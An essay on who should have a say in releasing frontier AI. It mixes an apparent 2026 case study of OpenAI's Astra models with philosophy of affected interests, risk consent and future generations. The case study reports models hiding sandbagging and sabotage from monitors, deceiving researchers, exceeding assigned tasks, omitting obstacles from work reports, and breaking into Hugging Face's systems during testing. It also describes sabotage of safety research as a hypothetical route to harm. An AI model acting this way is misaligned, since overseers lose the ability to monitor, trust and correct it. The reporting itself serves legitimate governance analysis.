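# Representation of future and affected people in decisions to release frontier AI

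## Who decides whether a frontier model is released, and who bears the risk?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. A small number of companies build these models and, for the most part, decide when to release them. Release, or deployment, means making a model available to the company's own staff, selected customers or the public. Far more people have a stake in a release decision than take part in it. They include paying customers, anyone whose bank or power supply runs on software that the model could help to attack, and perhaps people born long after the model has gone out of service. Philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about whether these people should have a say and how to give them one.

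*Affected people* are all those whose interests a release may touch, including non-users, people in other countries and people not yet born. *Future generations* are people who do not exist when the company decides but may live with the results. They matter most for long-horizon risks, which are possible harms that people would feel over decades or longer. The most extreme is human extinction. Others include a lasting loss of human control over AI systems and lock-in, in which values or power relations become so fixed that later people cannot change them. Lock-in would occur, for example, if a ruling group used AI to police and administer a country so thoroughly that no opposition could ever form again.

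Researchers disagree about how likely any of this is. The question of who decides can be addressed before they agree, because developers' own risk documents already describe serious near-term harm that could affect people who never agreed to the risk.

### From test results to release

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a written release procedure that can serve as an example, though other developers' rules differ in detail. The main document is its *Preparedness Framework*, a set of rules the company wrote for itself and first published in December 2023.

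Before deciding whether to release a new model, OpenAI staff test what it can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the capacity to help build better AI. They compare the results with two thresholds. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level could widen existing routes to severe harm, while a model at the Critical level could open new ones. At High, the company must have sufficient safeguards in place before it releases the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

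Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) describes two ways a model can count as Critical in cybersecurity under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's rules. The model may be able to find zero-days (previously unknown software flaws) of every severity and build working attacks on them, across many well-defended systems, without human involvement. Or it may be able to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a broad goal. Once a model meets either criterion, the rules call for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

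Such lines are less clear-cut than they look. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document, describes a test in which the model ranks how readily three bat coronaviruses enter cells carrying receptors from 35 mammals. OpenAI set the warning line at a score of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and Astra scored 0.42. The company admits that choosing the line was difficult. A member of the public probably could not have chosen it better, but the choice depends on a judgement about how early to raise the alarm, which is only partly technical.

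The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, then reviews whether the safeguards reduce the severe risks enough. It may recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and can reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions, and at some companies a trust or foundation has authority over the board. Developers also have legal duties in places including California and the European Union. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit these duties, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the basis for those practices.

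Release usually comes in stages. The company's staff use the model first, then chosen testers or customers, then subscribers and software developers, who connect their own programs to it through an API. Even the in-house stage can hurt outsiders. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working through a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accordingly treats development and internal testing as sources of risk in their own right. A public hearing on launch day would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

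### GPT-6 Astra: four weeks from warning to rollout

On the evening of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the news on 7 August, and OpenAI published its own statement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the same day. The statement bases the conclusion on several days of internal tests and on assessments by unnamed experts. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. It also said it would test the model with "relevant government agencies and select AI safety organizations", which it did not name. The public therefore learned of the possible danger within a day, but at that point the outside bodies had only a promise of involvement.

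OpenAI spent the next weeks on safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had already paused certain frontier training for two weeks, and it kept some larger training runs for future versions of Astra on hold for longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, after judging that it had met the conditions it had written for restarting.

OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, and found and used two zero-days during the test. In a separate trial, described in the system card, staff had Astra attack a widely used web browser without hints. It broke into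 a version lacking some protections after 29 hours and into the official release after 12 more.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Readers learned from one document, two days before the rollout began, that the model was Critical and that the company considered it safe enough to launch. That left little opportunity for anyone to object, and neither this post nor the one of 7 August describes a way to do so.

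The rollout started on 3 September with business customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for defensive security work. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reports that paying ChatGPT users, the API and Amazon's cloud service followed in that order within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work.

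Quite a few outsiders contributed before the launch. Irregular, a security laboratory, ran Astra on 226 hacking challenges. Astra solved 86, and the previous model solved 34. SecureBio, a non-profit, examined Astra's biological capabilities, and the firm Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and files could hijack it. OpenAI also names the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research in the card's contents list. Both evaluated the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Separately, 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists attended a two-day workshop on the biological dangers OpenAI expects from later models, and helped it choose tests and safeguards for those models.

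This was real influence over how OpenAI measures risk, but the tasks the company describes are measuring, reviewing and advising. The Safety Advisory Group used an internal safeguards report in making its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The public got a summary of that report, without details that could help attackers.

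OpenAI's leadership released Astra despite some known weaknesses. The company's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, states that Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it. In adversarial tests, Astra could hide that it was deliberately underperforming, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without triggering the internal monitors. OpenAI adds that these results came largely from tests in which staff told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security restrictions. Releasing it may well have been reasonable on that evidence, but it meant accepting some risk, part of which fell on people outside the company.

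The decision also extended beyond one product. By the end of September, OpenAI had added a section to the system card on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved, then replaced

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI's public explanation was milder, though it may describe the same behaviour. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorization or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

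OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite a strong commercial reason to launch it, which is evidence that companies in a race don't always release whatever they have. But the model had failed a standard that OpenAI set for itself, so people outside the company were relying on OpenAI to keep applying it.

By 27 October OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra to subscribers and developers at half the price of the earlier Terra. The model also meets the Critical cyber threshold, and Help Net Security reported that it kept the protections built for Astra.

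OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Bloomberg, the company had already briefly paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting the models off from the internet. The new model meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and is the first OpenAI has released outside the company at the High level for self-improvement. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the company evaluated the model's behaviour before wider internal use, improved the isolation of its research environments and built a central system, Control Room, that can stop a model's tasks.

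The safety results were mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra left obstacles out of reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Honest reporting was among the points on which OpenAI had faulted the shelved model. In early tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also worse than GPT-6 Astra at resisting attempts to get around its rules, and OpenAI then adjusted its limits on refusals. Because these comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, they do not show whether 6.2 improved on 6.1.

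Outside evaluators took part again, and one got different results from OpenAI's own. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi reads the company's biology results as showing very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research found large improvements. OpenAI kept the biological rating at High and released the model. The company may have been right, since a large improvement need not amount to Critical capability. But the case shows that an outside evaluator can publish a more worrying result without stopping a launch.

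### Four groups who may bear the risk

**Users** are the easiest group to find. They get the benefits directly, have agreed to terms of service, and can take their money elsewhere. Their risks include an agent that deletes data or makes a payment nobody approved. They also bear some of the burden of caution. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Astra's safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work as misuse and slow or stop it.

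**Non-users in the same country** have no contract and may get no direct benefit. OpenAI's own worst cases for Astra would affect them at least as much as its customers: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems, and a break-in to the international financial system with losses in the billions. During testing, Irregular found that Astra could exploit a flaw in a popular cloud database that let a stranger read and change its data. People whose records are in such databases may never have heard of Astra. These non-users can at least vote for the legislators who regulate OpenAI.

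**People abroad** use much the same browsers, phones and databases as people in the developer's country, so they are similarly exposed to cyberattacks, but they have no vote there. Britons have a partial link to the Astra decision through UK AISI, which tested the model. OpenAI's documents record no comparable role for most countries. Many people abroad are also users, so they have leverage as customers.

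**Future generations** cannot buy, vote or complain, but a model released in 2026 could conceivably affect them. The passages of the GPT-6.2 system card that thezvi quotes describe one possible route. A model that helps with AI research could tamper with results or training data in ways that look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm. If human reviewers missed the changes, later models could end up with weaker safety measures. OpenAI presents this as a danger to guard against and does not estimate its likelihood. The quoted passages do not claim that the damage would last for generations.

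All four groups may also gain from a release. OpenAI argues that capable models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and delaying a model that would have sped up medical research can lead to deaths. Someone representing future generations would therefore not vote against every release.

### What counts as a say

Safeguards can *protect* people who know nothing about them. Astra's refusals and monitors are meant to protect non-users in this way. A company *informs* people when it tells them what it has found or decided, as OpenAI did on 7 August. It *consults* them when it asks for their views but keeps the decision. A company may consult people about how a model should behave but not about whether to release it, and the two are easy to confuse.

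A representative acts for others in a decision, ordinarily with their authorization and under their control. Irregular and UK AISI may have made everyone safer, but their documented role was to test a model, and affected people did not appoint them to argue their case. People not yet born cannot authorize anyone, so they can have at most a proxy representative, meaning one whom the people represented can neither appoint nor dismiss.

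Four tests help to tell how much of a say any arrangement gives:

1. **Who may speak?** A channel may be open to all affected people, or only to customers, officials or experts whom the company picks. The named outside participants in the Astra decision were specialists.
2. **Do they speak before release?** Comments after a launch can improve the next model. They cannot undo an attack that has already happened, and for some dangers the relevant moment is the start of internal use. Astra's outside testers did come in before the public launch.
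3. **Does the result bind?** A binding channel is a procedure whose result the decision-maker must follow or is legally obliged to answer. OpenAI's leadership can reject even its own advisory group's recommendation.
4. **Do people abroad and future people count?** They may count because they can take part, because someone has a duty to speak for them, or only because the decision-maker chooses to consider them. A safeguard against a self-spreading attack protects a stranger in another country, and perhaps that stranger's grandchildren, without giving either of them any way to contest the release.

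## Do people exposed to the risk have a claim to a say?

OpenAI built safeguards into Astra that protect many people who had no part in the decision to release it. Philosophers have two main arguments that such people were owed a say. One is based on how a release affects people's interests, and the other on the danger it puts them in without their agreement.

### The argument from affected interests

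The all-affected principle is the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law, and its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. For frontier AI, the argument runs:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to influence it.
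2. Releasing a frontier model can affect the interests of nearly everyone.
3. The principle covers companies' decisions as well as governments'.
4. Therefore nearly everyone should be able to influence the release.

Fung and Gray illustrate the first premise with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulphur into the atmosphere. This gives some countries milder weather and others worse storms. Neither Texas nor the federal government stops him, and the countries harmed have no democratic way to object.

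The best-known modern defence of the principle is Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Goodin concludes that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that *possibly* affects them. The word "possibly" matters because who is affected depends on how a decision turns out. A release may affect only subscribers and a few competitors if it goes well, but everybody if it goes badly. Once the outcome is known, it is too late to consult the people affected. The only way to be sure of including them is to include everyone who might be affected, which for a large decision could be almost the whole world.

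Many readers take Goodin's conclusion as a sign that the argument has gone wrong. Dahl mentioned a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections. Fung and Gray reply that such results may be a merit of the principle now that so many problems cross borders. Goodin's conclusion is less strange for frontier AI than for a town's parking rules, because the worst outcomes of AI would affect everyone.

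The third premise is less secure. Dahl and Goodin state the principle for governments, but most of the other contributors to Fung and Gray's volume extend it to companies and other organizations. Goodin adds in his chapter of that volume, *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), that the principle determines who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote. It does not determine which matters those are. So even if a release affects everyone, it does not follow from this alone that everyone should vote on it.

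Lazar and Pascal (2023) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that a democratic public should decide whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all, and what limits to put on it, because it could reshape the economy, politics and culture. They define AGI as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. Their case is strong for such a system but weaker for a routine chatbot upgrade.

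The main rival to Goodin's view is the all-subjected principle, which holds that only people bound by a rule are owed a say in making it. On this view, governments owe their citizens a vote because they can coerce them, but a company that releases a model can't coerce the people it affects. A hospital patient whose records leak after an AI-assisted attack has been harmed but was never under the company's authority. The patient has a say through the legislature whose laws the company must obey, and a patient in another country has no say.

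Goodin argues that the rival principle, that people subject to a law should have a vote on it, would also extend the vote across borders. States already claim the power to prosecute foreigners who counterfeit their currency or plan terrorism, wherever they do it, so by this principle those foreigners should have a vote on those laws. But the principle covers only laws, so foreigners could claim a say in an American statute that punished them for misusing a model, though not in the decision to release the model.

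Ben Saunders's *Defining the demos* (2012) makes a different objection, that democracy is about people acting together and not everyone with interests can act. Infants cannot, and neither can people not yet born. Saunders would ask less about who makes a decision and more about what anyone may permissibly do. If a release is too dangerous, nobody should make it, so a fair vote among the people in danger is the wrong remedy.

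### The argument from imposed risk

Risk imposition means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, reports that many philosophers accept a right against it, alongside the right not to be harmed. The second argument builds on that right:

1. People have a right, though not an absolute one, that others not expose them to serious risk without their consent.
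2. Releasing a frontier model can expose people all over the world to such a risk.
3. The companies have not obtained those people's consent.
4. Therefore a release wrongs them unless something overrides the right.

Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that a person's right not to be exposed to risk can be overridden only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic arguably qualifies, because most people whom drivers endanger also benefit from roads. An average benefit to humanity would not be enough, because Hansson requires a benefit to each person at risk.

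In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström applies this kind of reasoning to AI companies. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares this with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, deciding whether to release GPT-5. Altman's decision could do far more good than saving five minutes, but also far more damage, and nobody has a reliable figure for the risk. The taxi driver also asked his passengers first, whereas Altman did not ask the people his decision might endanger.

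Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of the AI companies, makes the complaint more forcefully in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, calling it tyranny to build such a technology without people's permission. Torres recalls that in 2016 Altman spoke of letting "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a governance board, and says OpenAI never did so. Torres also predicts that the public would vote to end the effort, but the surveys cited in the essay do not show this. In one, by Pew, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, but people who are concerned may still want the technology.

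### What a 1% risk would mean

Suppose a release carried a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The 1% is only illustrative, since nobody can measure a particular model's risk that precisely. The expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives. This is the average over many such gambles, in each of which either everyone dies or nobody does.

Häggström runs the same calculation with a chance of one in a million and gets 8,000 expected deaths. He does not treat the result as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute the conclusions reached by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. This concern is weaker at 1%, a probability that people take seriously when they get into a car.

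Each individual in the example faces a risk of 1 in 100. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites limits that the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation published in 2020. The regulator treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A person would take about 100 years to accumulate a 1 in 100 risk at the upper limit, and about 10,000 years at the lower.

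Aviation has a stricter-looking standard of one in a billion, which *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) attributes to expert consensus. Engineers apply it per flight hour to each type of catastrophic failure. At that rate, a passenger would have to fly nonstop for over 1,100 years to reach a 1% chance of experiencing one such failure.

These comparisons are rough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that industries define and calculate acceptable risk in different ways, and that no single method suits them all. Nuclear and aviation engineers also have decades of operating records, while the 1% is an assumption. Still, these differences are unlikely to explain gaps this large. The limits may even be too lenient for a risk that everyone shares. A release that met the one-in-a-million figure for each person would have an expected loss of 8,000 lives,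 because it would expose the entire world at once.

Risks also add up over successive releases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction, his "Faust parameter", from AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each model separately. If every release independently carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. At 1%, it would take 69 releases.

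Many developers consider marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines. If the baseline is the previous model, the risk added by each release can look small while the total keeps growing. Someone who agreed to the risk added by one release has not agreed to the risk added by all of them.

### The Trinity test

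Scientists have made a decision of this sort before. As the Manhattan Project prepared for the first nuclear test, some of its physicists worried that the blast might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it would not. Three of them studied the question and found ignition very unlikely, but, as Häggström recounts, their report, dated 1946, still ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The project had already carried out the test in July 1945, in secret, so the public had no chance to object.

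The atmosphere did not ignite, and physicists now know that it could not have. But those in charge did not know this at the time, so on the evidence they had, they were risking other people's lives. If that was wrong, the good outcome does not make it right. Similarly, OpenAI has released GPT-5 and several stronger models since Häggström wrote, without the catastrophe he feared. That is some evidence about the risk, but it does not settle whether the company was entitled to take it.

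Häggström finds a caveat similar to the physicists' in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI judged that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, added that the risks needed further research, and released the model. But the physicists had one well-defined question that a calculation could answer, whereas no comparable theory predicts what an AI model will do. They also had a wartime reason for secrecy, which a company launching a commercial product lacks.

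A later test is a warning against leaving such judgements entirely to experts. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, describes Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested in the Pacific in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. People living downwind might have asked what would happen if the designers were wrong, although consulting the public would not have corrected the physics.

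### Consent, vetoes and everyday risks

Consent to a risk normally requires that a person can avoid it by refusing. The millions of people who willingly use AI products have perhaps accepted some of the risks, such as a wrong answer or a botched task. But they cannot consent on behalf of their neighbours, and nobody can opt out of a danger that also reaches non-users, such as an attack on the power grid, by cancelling a subscription.

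Requiring everyone's actual consent, however, would give each person on Earth a veto, a problem Häggström takes from Hansson. Such a veto would stop large projects, including many that have made people richer and healthier. But if people had no veto, some would bear risks they had refused, which in Hansson's view would no longer be informed consent. Häggström therefore gives up the medical model and asks for democratic consent by the population as a whole. In his 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests a solid majority of the world's people. This avoids the veto, but it gives each person a fair say rather than a right to refuse the risk, so people in the minority would still face a danger they hadn't agreed to.

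A related objection is that virtually everything people do puts others at some risk. If each of us had a right against all such risk, nobody could permissibly drive a car or light a stove. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers whether the right could cover only risks above some threshold, or whether people could be allowed to infringe it if they pay compensation. It finds serious practical difficulties with both proposals and concludes that the problem seems fatal to the right unless someone can give an adequate account of the threshold.

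Compensation cannot work for extinction, since nobody would be left to pay or receive it, so the argument needs a threshold below which a risk counts as trivial. Häggström would not object to a chance of one in 10³⁰, and hardly anyone would call 1 in 100 trivial. Reasonable people disagree about the wide range in between, and whoever sets the threshold within that range decides how much danger everyone else must live with.

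*Bounding the Black Box* argues that engineers cannot settle acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI and that companies should not certify their own. It calls for structured public deliberation, which it says no major jurisdiction has yet undertaken. This seems to me the best response to the paralysis problem, because it treats the lack of an obvious threshold as a reason to involve the people who will live under whichever one is chosen.

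### The cost of delay

Delaying a release can also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, might prevent many of those deaths. Bostrom compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that a launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This cut-off depends heavily on how many years superintelligence is assumed to add. If it extended the average remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the cut-off would fall to about 33%.

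The model in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* counts only the interests of people alive today. In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he would not defend that as the correct moral view overall. Häggström's main complaint is that the paper does not discuss consent. The surgery comparison makes the omission more noticeable, because a surgeon normally asks for the patient's consent, however good the odds.

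How much a particular release would help also matters. In the 1% example, the expected loss of 80 million lives equals about 470 days of deaths from all causes worldwide. If a release would end all death at once, delaying it 16 months to remove the risk would lead to about as many deaths as it prevented. If the release would prevent only one death in a thousand, the delay would have to last well over a thousand years to do the same. This crude calculation ignores how long each life would last, but it shows that an argument about superintelligence does not automatically apply to the next commercial model.

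In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to move quickly to the necessary capability and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, but a pause of that length would leave time to hear from the people affected. They would not all want the same thing. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to hurry than people who are young and comfortable, so a company that claims to speak for humanity would be taking sides between them.

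### Is the danger too speculative?

Estimates of the risk of extinction vary widely. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many experts put it at around 10%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a survey question given to 241 AI models, where the median answer was also 10%. The models' answers varied far less than those of human experts, but this agreement is weak support for the figure because the models learned from much the same human writing.

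AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organization, thinks such numbers do damage. Its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how some researchers and companies reason about them. They take experts' personal judgements from surveys and use them in calculations as if they were measurements. When even a small probability is multiplied by an almost endless number of future lives, preventing extinction outweighs every present concern, including violations of human rights. The result looks neutral because nobody favours extinction. Companies can also appear responsible by studying distant dangers while avoiding accountability for harm they are causing now.

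Part of this criticism does not apply to the 1% example, which counts only people already alive. But the 1% probability is still a guess, and the 80 million figure calculated from it is no more reliable. Nobody's right to a say should depend on that figure.

The cyberattacks that OpenAI itself lists as Astra's worst cases are enough to raise the question of consent. AlgorithmWatch wants governance based on rights and participation, so it objects less to giving affected people a say than to letting talk of extinction decide who gets one. That danger is real, because a body set up to speak for humanity's long-term future could easily drown out the complaints that workers and people living near data centres have about the present.

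People exposed to a risk still have a claim to a say when the risk is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that people should take expert warnings seriously because the potential harm is so great. I think that when nobody can calculate a risk well, the decision depends more on how much danger people are willing to tolerate, and AI developers have no special authority to decide that.

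### Veto, vote, hearing or justification

Neither argument gives each person a veto. A dangerous enough release might be wrong regardless of who had agreed to it, but that would be a limit on what companies may do, as Saunders would put it, rather than a power each person holds.

The case for a vote is stronger, but it depends on showing that releases are a matter for public decision. That is plausible for a system that might end human control, but hard to believe for every product update. It makes more sense for people to vote, directly or through representatives, on how much risk is acceptable and who checks it, since such a rule could cover every company without a new vote for each model. Tens of thousands of people signed a 2025 statement opposing superintelligence until there is, among other things, "strong public buy-in", but no institution exists through which the whole world could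 give it.

Giving affected people a hearing requires less than giving them control over the decision. Fung and Gray's forms of influence include standing to speak and a duty on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. People could be heard in a citizens' assembly, for example.

The claim to a justification is the hardest to deny. On Hansson's account, a company may expose people to risk only if the arrangement is fair and benefits each of them, so it should be able to explain to them how the arrangement meets both conditions. Häggström likewise puts the burden on developers to show, before deployment, that the risk is small. Goodin (2010) observes in *Global democracy* that countries limited arbitrary rule and made their rulers accountable long before they gave everyone the vote, and suggests that global democracy might begin the same way.

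The two arguments support giving people exposed to the risk a chance to speak before the release, a right to a reasoned answer from the company, and a share in setting the level of risk that no company may exceed. A hearing that a company can ignore would not satisfy either argument. Lazar and Pascal warn that a company that accepts public input still controls the agenda and decides where input is welcome.

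## Can people who do not yet exist be represented?

People who will be born in 2090 cannot attend a hearing in 2026, demand reasons from a company or vote on how much risk is acceptable. They can have a part in today's release decisions only if someone alive today acts on their behalf. Philosophers disagree about whether such a stand-in would really represent anyone, and about whether democracy calls for one.

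Voters ordinarily choose a representative, make their opinions known and vote the representative out if they are dissatisfied. People who do not yet exist can do none of this, as Setälä (2024) points out in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*. They also cannot informally correct those who speak for them, as farmers can when a minister claims to know what they want. Small children cannot do so either, but they may one day grow up and denounce a bad guardian. Future generations come too late to do the same, because by the time some of them exist, their representatives will be gone, as Thompson (2010) notes in *Representing Future Generations*.

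The political theorist Michael Saward has a looser account, in which representation starts when someone claims to stand for a group, and the group accepts or rejects the claim. This covers unelected representatives, such as young climate activists who speak for future generations. But the unborn cannot accept or reject a claim, so even this account needs some adjustment to fit them.

Thompson thinks trying to represent future people is worthwhile because democracies favour the present. Voters prefer benefits that arrive soon, and politicians want results before their terms end. He also sees some good in this bias, since a government that answers to living people is less likely to sacrifice them for a visionary's distant goal. Anyone who speaks for future people in decisions about AI could give them too little weight or ask the living to give up almost anything for them.

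### Unknown preferences

People in 2150 might be grateful that a company released a model early, because the release sped up medical research, or they might wish the company had waited. They would probably disagree among themselves, and a proxy who claimed to know their wishes in detail would be guessing.

Some guesses about what future people will want are safer than others, though. Thompson quotes the philosopher Brian Barry's remark that our remote descendants are unlikely to want skin cancer or soil erosion. By the same reasoning, they are unlikely to want a power grid that strangers can switch off or a government they can never remove. Thompson adds that uncertainty is a reason to protect later people's ability to make collective decisions, so that they can work out for themselves what they want.

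*Representing future generations in the political process* (Baumann, 2020) describes a suggestion by the AI researcher Paul Christiano for making guesses about future people's views less partisan. Each year, a survey would ask the public whether decisions made 10, 20 or 30 years earlier had been mistakes. Traders would bet in advance on the answers, so a regulator in 2026 could look up the odds that people in 2046 will regret a particular release. Baumann is unsure that this would work over a century. The odds would also leave out the risk of human extinction, because bets on the 2046 survey pay out only if people are alive to answer it.

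### The non-identity problem

A more puzzling difficulty comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Suppose a company releases a model that changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later because of it will have a different child. These differences spread, and after several generations perhaps nobody alive would have existed without the release.

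Suppose that the release also weakened the institutions that keep AI under control. A woman born in 2150 lives with the consequences and complains that the company harmed her in 2026. But if the company had held the model back, she would never have been born. As long as her life is worth living, the release did not make her worse off. It is therefore hard to say what complaint a proxy could have made on her behalf.

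In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö denies that we can affect people who live several generations after us. If he is right, leaving them out of our decisions does not breach the all-affected principle. His claim is easier to accept if "affecting" people means making particular individuals better or worse off. In the everyday sense, though, whatever makes a government impossible to remove affects the people who later grow up under it.

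The problem also concerns only people whose conception depends on the decision. It does not arise for today's schoolchildren, who already exist, even though many of them will still be alive in 2090.

The best argument for representing people who do not yet exist is that a proxy need not speak for particular individuals. Rules against building on unstable ground, for example, are justified because they protect whoever lives in the houses, even if nobody knows who that will be. Thompson suggests representing something like the value of human flourishing in the future. He admits that this fits badly with ordinary political representation, in which a representative has identifiable constituents. The argument therefore preserves the duty to later people, but it makes the proxy more like the guardian of a standard than a member of parliament.

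Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, can avoid the problem by comparing whole outcomes, regardless of who lives in them. Thompson sees two drawbacks. Citizens care most about the future when they think individuals will suffer, so a more abstract appeal may move them less. Maximizing total well-being also favours an ever larger population, even if each person's life becomes much worse.

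### People who may never exist

A proxy for future generations would take part in a release decision that partly determines whether those generations ever exist. If the release led to human extinction, no later generation would exist to complain about it, and the proxy would turn out to have represented nobody. If the release went well, the proxy might have represented billions of people.

Baumann asks whether we should cooperate with "merely possible" generations. The question belongs to population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how to value lives that our choices create or prevent. Some philosophers think a future without people would be an immense loss even if everyone alive now died peacefully of old age, while others doubt that never being born can be a loss to anyone.

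The argument against a release that might cause extinction does not require agreement about future people, because extinction would kill everyone alive. The earlier example, in which a 1% risk meant 80 million expected deaths, counted only people alive today. For lesser dangers, it makes sense to protect the interests of people who may never exist, much as a couple can save for grandchildren they may never have. But it remains an open question whether preventing those people from existing would wrong them, and a proxy who assumed an answer would be taking a side.

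### A hundred billion votes

One of the first practical questions Zwarthoed (2018) raises in *Political Representation of Future Generations* is how many representatives future people should have. If each person had one vote, and 8 billion living people voted on a release alongside proxies for 100 billion future people, the proxies would hold about 93% of the votes. They could outvote the living even if every living person disagreed with them.

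The figure of 100 billion is only an illustration, but proxies would have a majority if they represented any more than 8 billion future people. Giving each future person less than a full vote would prevent this, but someone would have to choose the fraction. With 100 billion future people, limiting the proxies to a third of the total vote would mean counting each future person as one twenty-fifth of a living one, a fraction that does not follow from the idea of political equality.

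Proposals to reserve seats in parliament for future people usually set an arbitrary quota, typically two. Thompson objects that two members would have little influence, and that any fixed number departs from equal representation. Proposals also differ on who would elect these members. Andrew Dobson proposed an electorate drawn from environmental groups, which would give their members two votes and everyone else one. Kristian Ekeli proposed giving every citizen a second vote, to elect special representatives who could delay laws. Under his plan, the state would have to decide which parties sincerely cared about the future.

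Thompson would place representatives of future people outside the legislature instead of treating future people as a voting bloc. His partial model is the tribunes of ancient Rome, independent officials who protected the common people and could at one time veto laws. One advocate can explain a danger facing 100 billion people as well as a thousand advocates can. The number of people at risk is still a reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't determine how many advocates they need.

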